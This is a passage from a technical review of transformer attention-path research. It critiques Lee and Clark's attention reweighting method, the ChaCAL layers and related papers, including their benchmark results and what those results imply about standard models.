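Here C is a constant that covers the effects of the value weights, feed-forward parts and normalization. The matrix product is the attention rollout score without the division by two in each layer, so it is 2ʳ times as large.

In the last layer, token d attends to various tokens w, each of which may already contain information from s. Token d lacks separate control over that information because lowering its attention weight on w reduces everything it receives from w, not only the part that came from s.

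An upper limit allows strong influence without showing that it occurs. The derivation also treats attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out cases in which token s changes which tokens another token attends to.

The second part of their argument concerns information that all tokens share. Suppose indirect paths have added the same vector to every token that d can attend to. For a given query, this changes all of d's attention scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. The attention weights stay the same, and because they sum to one, the weighted average contains the shared vector at full strength. Lee and Clark argue that such information builds up from layer to layer, a process they call the runway cascade.

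The algebra holds for any shared vector, whatever its origin. It doesn't show that trained models accumulate harmful amounts of shared information, since a head's value weights could filter it out. Lee and Clark also acknowledge that normalization and feed-forward layers complicate the analysis.

### Reweighting direct attention

Their remedy reduces direct attention to tokens that the runway already seems to represent. As a summary of token d's runway, they use the token just before it, d − 1. They compare this token with each earlier token m:

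r(d, m) = σ(u(d − 1) · u(m) / √k)

Here u is a token's value vector in one of the heads, k is the length of that vector, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The layer multiplies the attention weight A(d, m) by 1 − r(d, m), then rescales the row to sum to one. It does not apply this reduction to token d itself, token d − 1 or the first token of the text.

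For example, suppose token d puts 0.4 of its weight on each of two earlier tokens and 0.2 on itself. If r is 0.8 for the first earlier token and 0.2 for the second, their weights become 0.13 and 0.53, and d's weight on itself rises to 0.33.

This rule does not measure paths. Two tokens can have similar value vectors because the same word occurs twice, even if no information has passed between them. Lee and Clark also tried replacing token d − 1 with an average of all preceding tokens, with almost the same results. The method may therefore work by discouraging repeated content, regardless of how that content spread.

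The models had 50 to 750 million parameters, and each trained on 20 billion tokens, in most cases with texts of 1,024 tokens. In the passkey test in the table, a 450-million-parameter model has to find a random five-digit number hidden in a text.

| Measure | Standard | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at training length, about 120 million parameters | 3.255 | 3.238 |
| Loss at training length, about 750 million parameters | 2.905 | 2.894 |
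| Loss on books, 1,024 tokens | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Loss on books, 2,048 tokens | 5.58 | 5.34 |
| Passkey retrieval, 1,280 tokens | Below 20% | Above 60% |
| Training speed, tokens per second | 88,955 | 61,039 |

At the training length, the gain is small, about 0.02 by Lee and Clark's estimate. The reweighted model's training throughput is 31% lower, so a standard model could process about 46% more text in the same time, which might be enough to close the gap. The reweighted model's advantage is much larger on longer texts. With 1,216 tokens, the standard model was also worse at finding numbers in the middle of the text, a weakness the reweighted model did not have.

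It is less clear that controlling indirect paths causes this advantage. On average, the rule reduces attention to distant tokens most, and a simple distance penalty might also help with texts longer than those seen in training. Lee and Clark compared their method with ALiBi, which applies such a penalty, and achieved a lower loss. However, using ALiBi also meant replacing the standard model's position encoding, and the comparison appears to cover only the training length.

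The reasoning benchmarks don't settle the question either. The reweighted model gained 0.1 to 1.5 points on four of them and lost 0.9 on the fifth. The largest gain was on ARC-Challenge, which Lee and Clark associate with multi-hop reasoning, but both scores there (24.7% and 26.1%) were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Their diagnosis is compatible with ChaCAL's success, because a shallow model may lack the one chain it needs, while many weak paths in a deeper model may add up to unhelpful background information.

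### Why a better layer isn't evidence about standard models

A new layer can improve a model by making a computation more efficient, even if standard attention can already do it. Five standard layers solve the same reference chains as one ChaCAL layer, so a standard model can evidently learn to follow them across layers. The comparison with a single standard layer shows that one layer is too few, which isn't a problem for most language models. A fairer comparison would let the standard model use more layers with the same total amount of computation.

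Training also adapts the rest of the model to the new layer. Feng and colleagues started from the weights of RoBERTa, a standard pretrained model. After they added the sparse pattern and diffusion, the initial prediction error was 3.52 bits per character, compared with 2.02 for RoBERTa. After 50,000 training steps, it had fallen to 1.68. The original weights didn't suit the new calculation, so the trained model's success is weak evidence about which paths RoBERTa used.

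The improvement may also have a different cause. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) replaces A with I − A in some heads, which subtracts the attention-weighted average from each token's own value. This adds no extra hops within a layer. The proposed explanation for the improvement is that the change makes the representations of related tokens more similar across layers.

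A layer's formula can contain matrix powers even if the layer isn't meant to provide missing paths. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) proposes correcting each value before storing it, by subtracting what the memory already returns for the same key. This correction is meant to make recall more accurate. Earlier values have been corrected the same way, so the corrected values solve a triangular system much like ChaCAL's. Expanding the solution gives powers of a matrix of similarities between keys.

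A lack of improvement is just as hard to interpret. ChaCAL may have failed to help GPT-2 because the model already follows the chains it needs across its layers, because ordinary text contains few such chains, or because fine-tuning was too short.

An analyst could test whether a trained ChaCAL model uses its extra paths by setting γ to zero or cutting one link of a known chain, with the other weights unchanged. For a standard model, the analyst would have to intervene on the connections between layers. To get evidence that standard models lack a useful path, the analyst would need a task on which they still fail with more layers and equal computation, but succeed with a layer that supplies the path.
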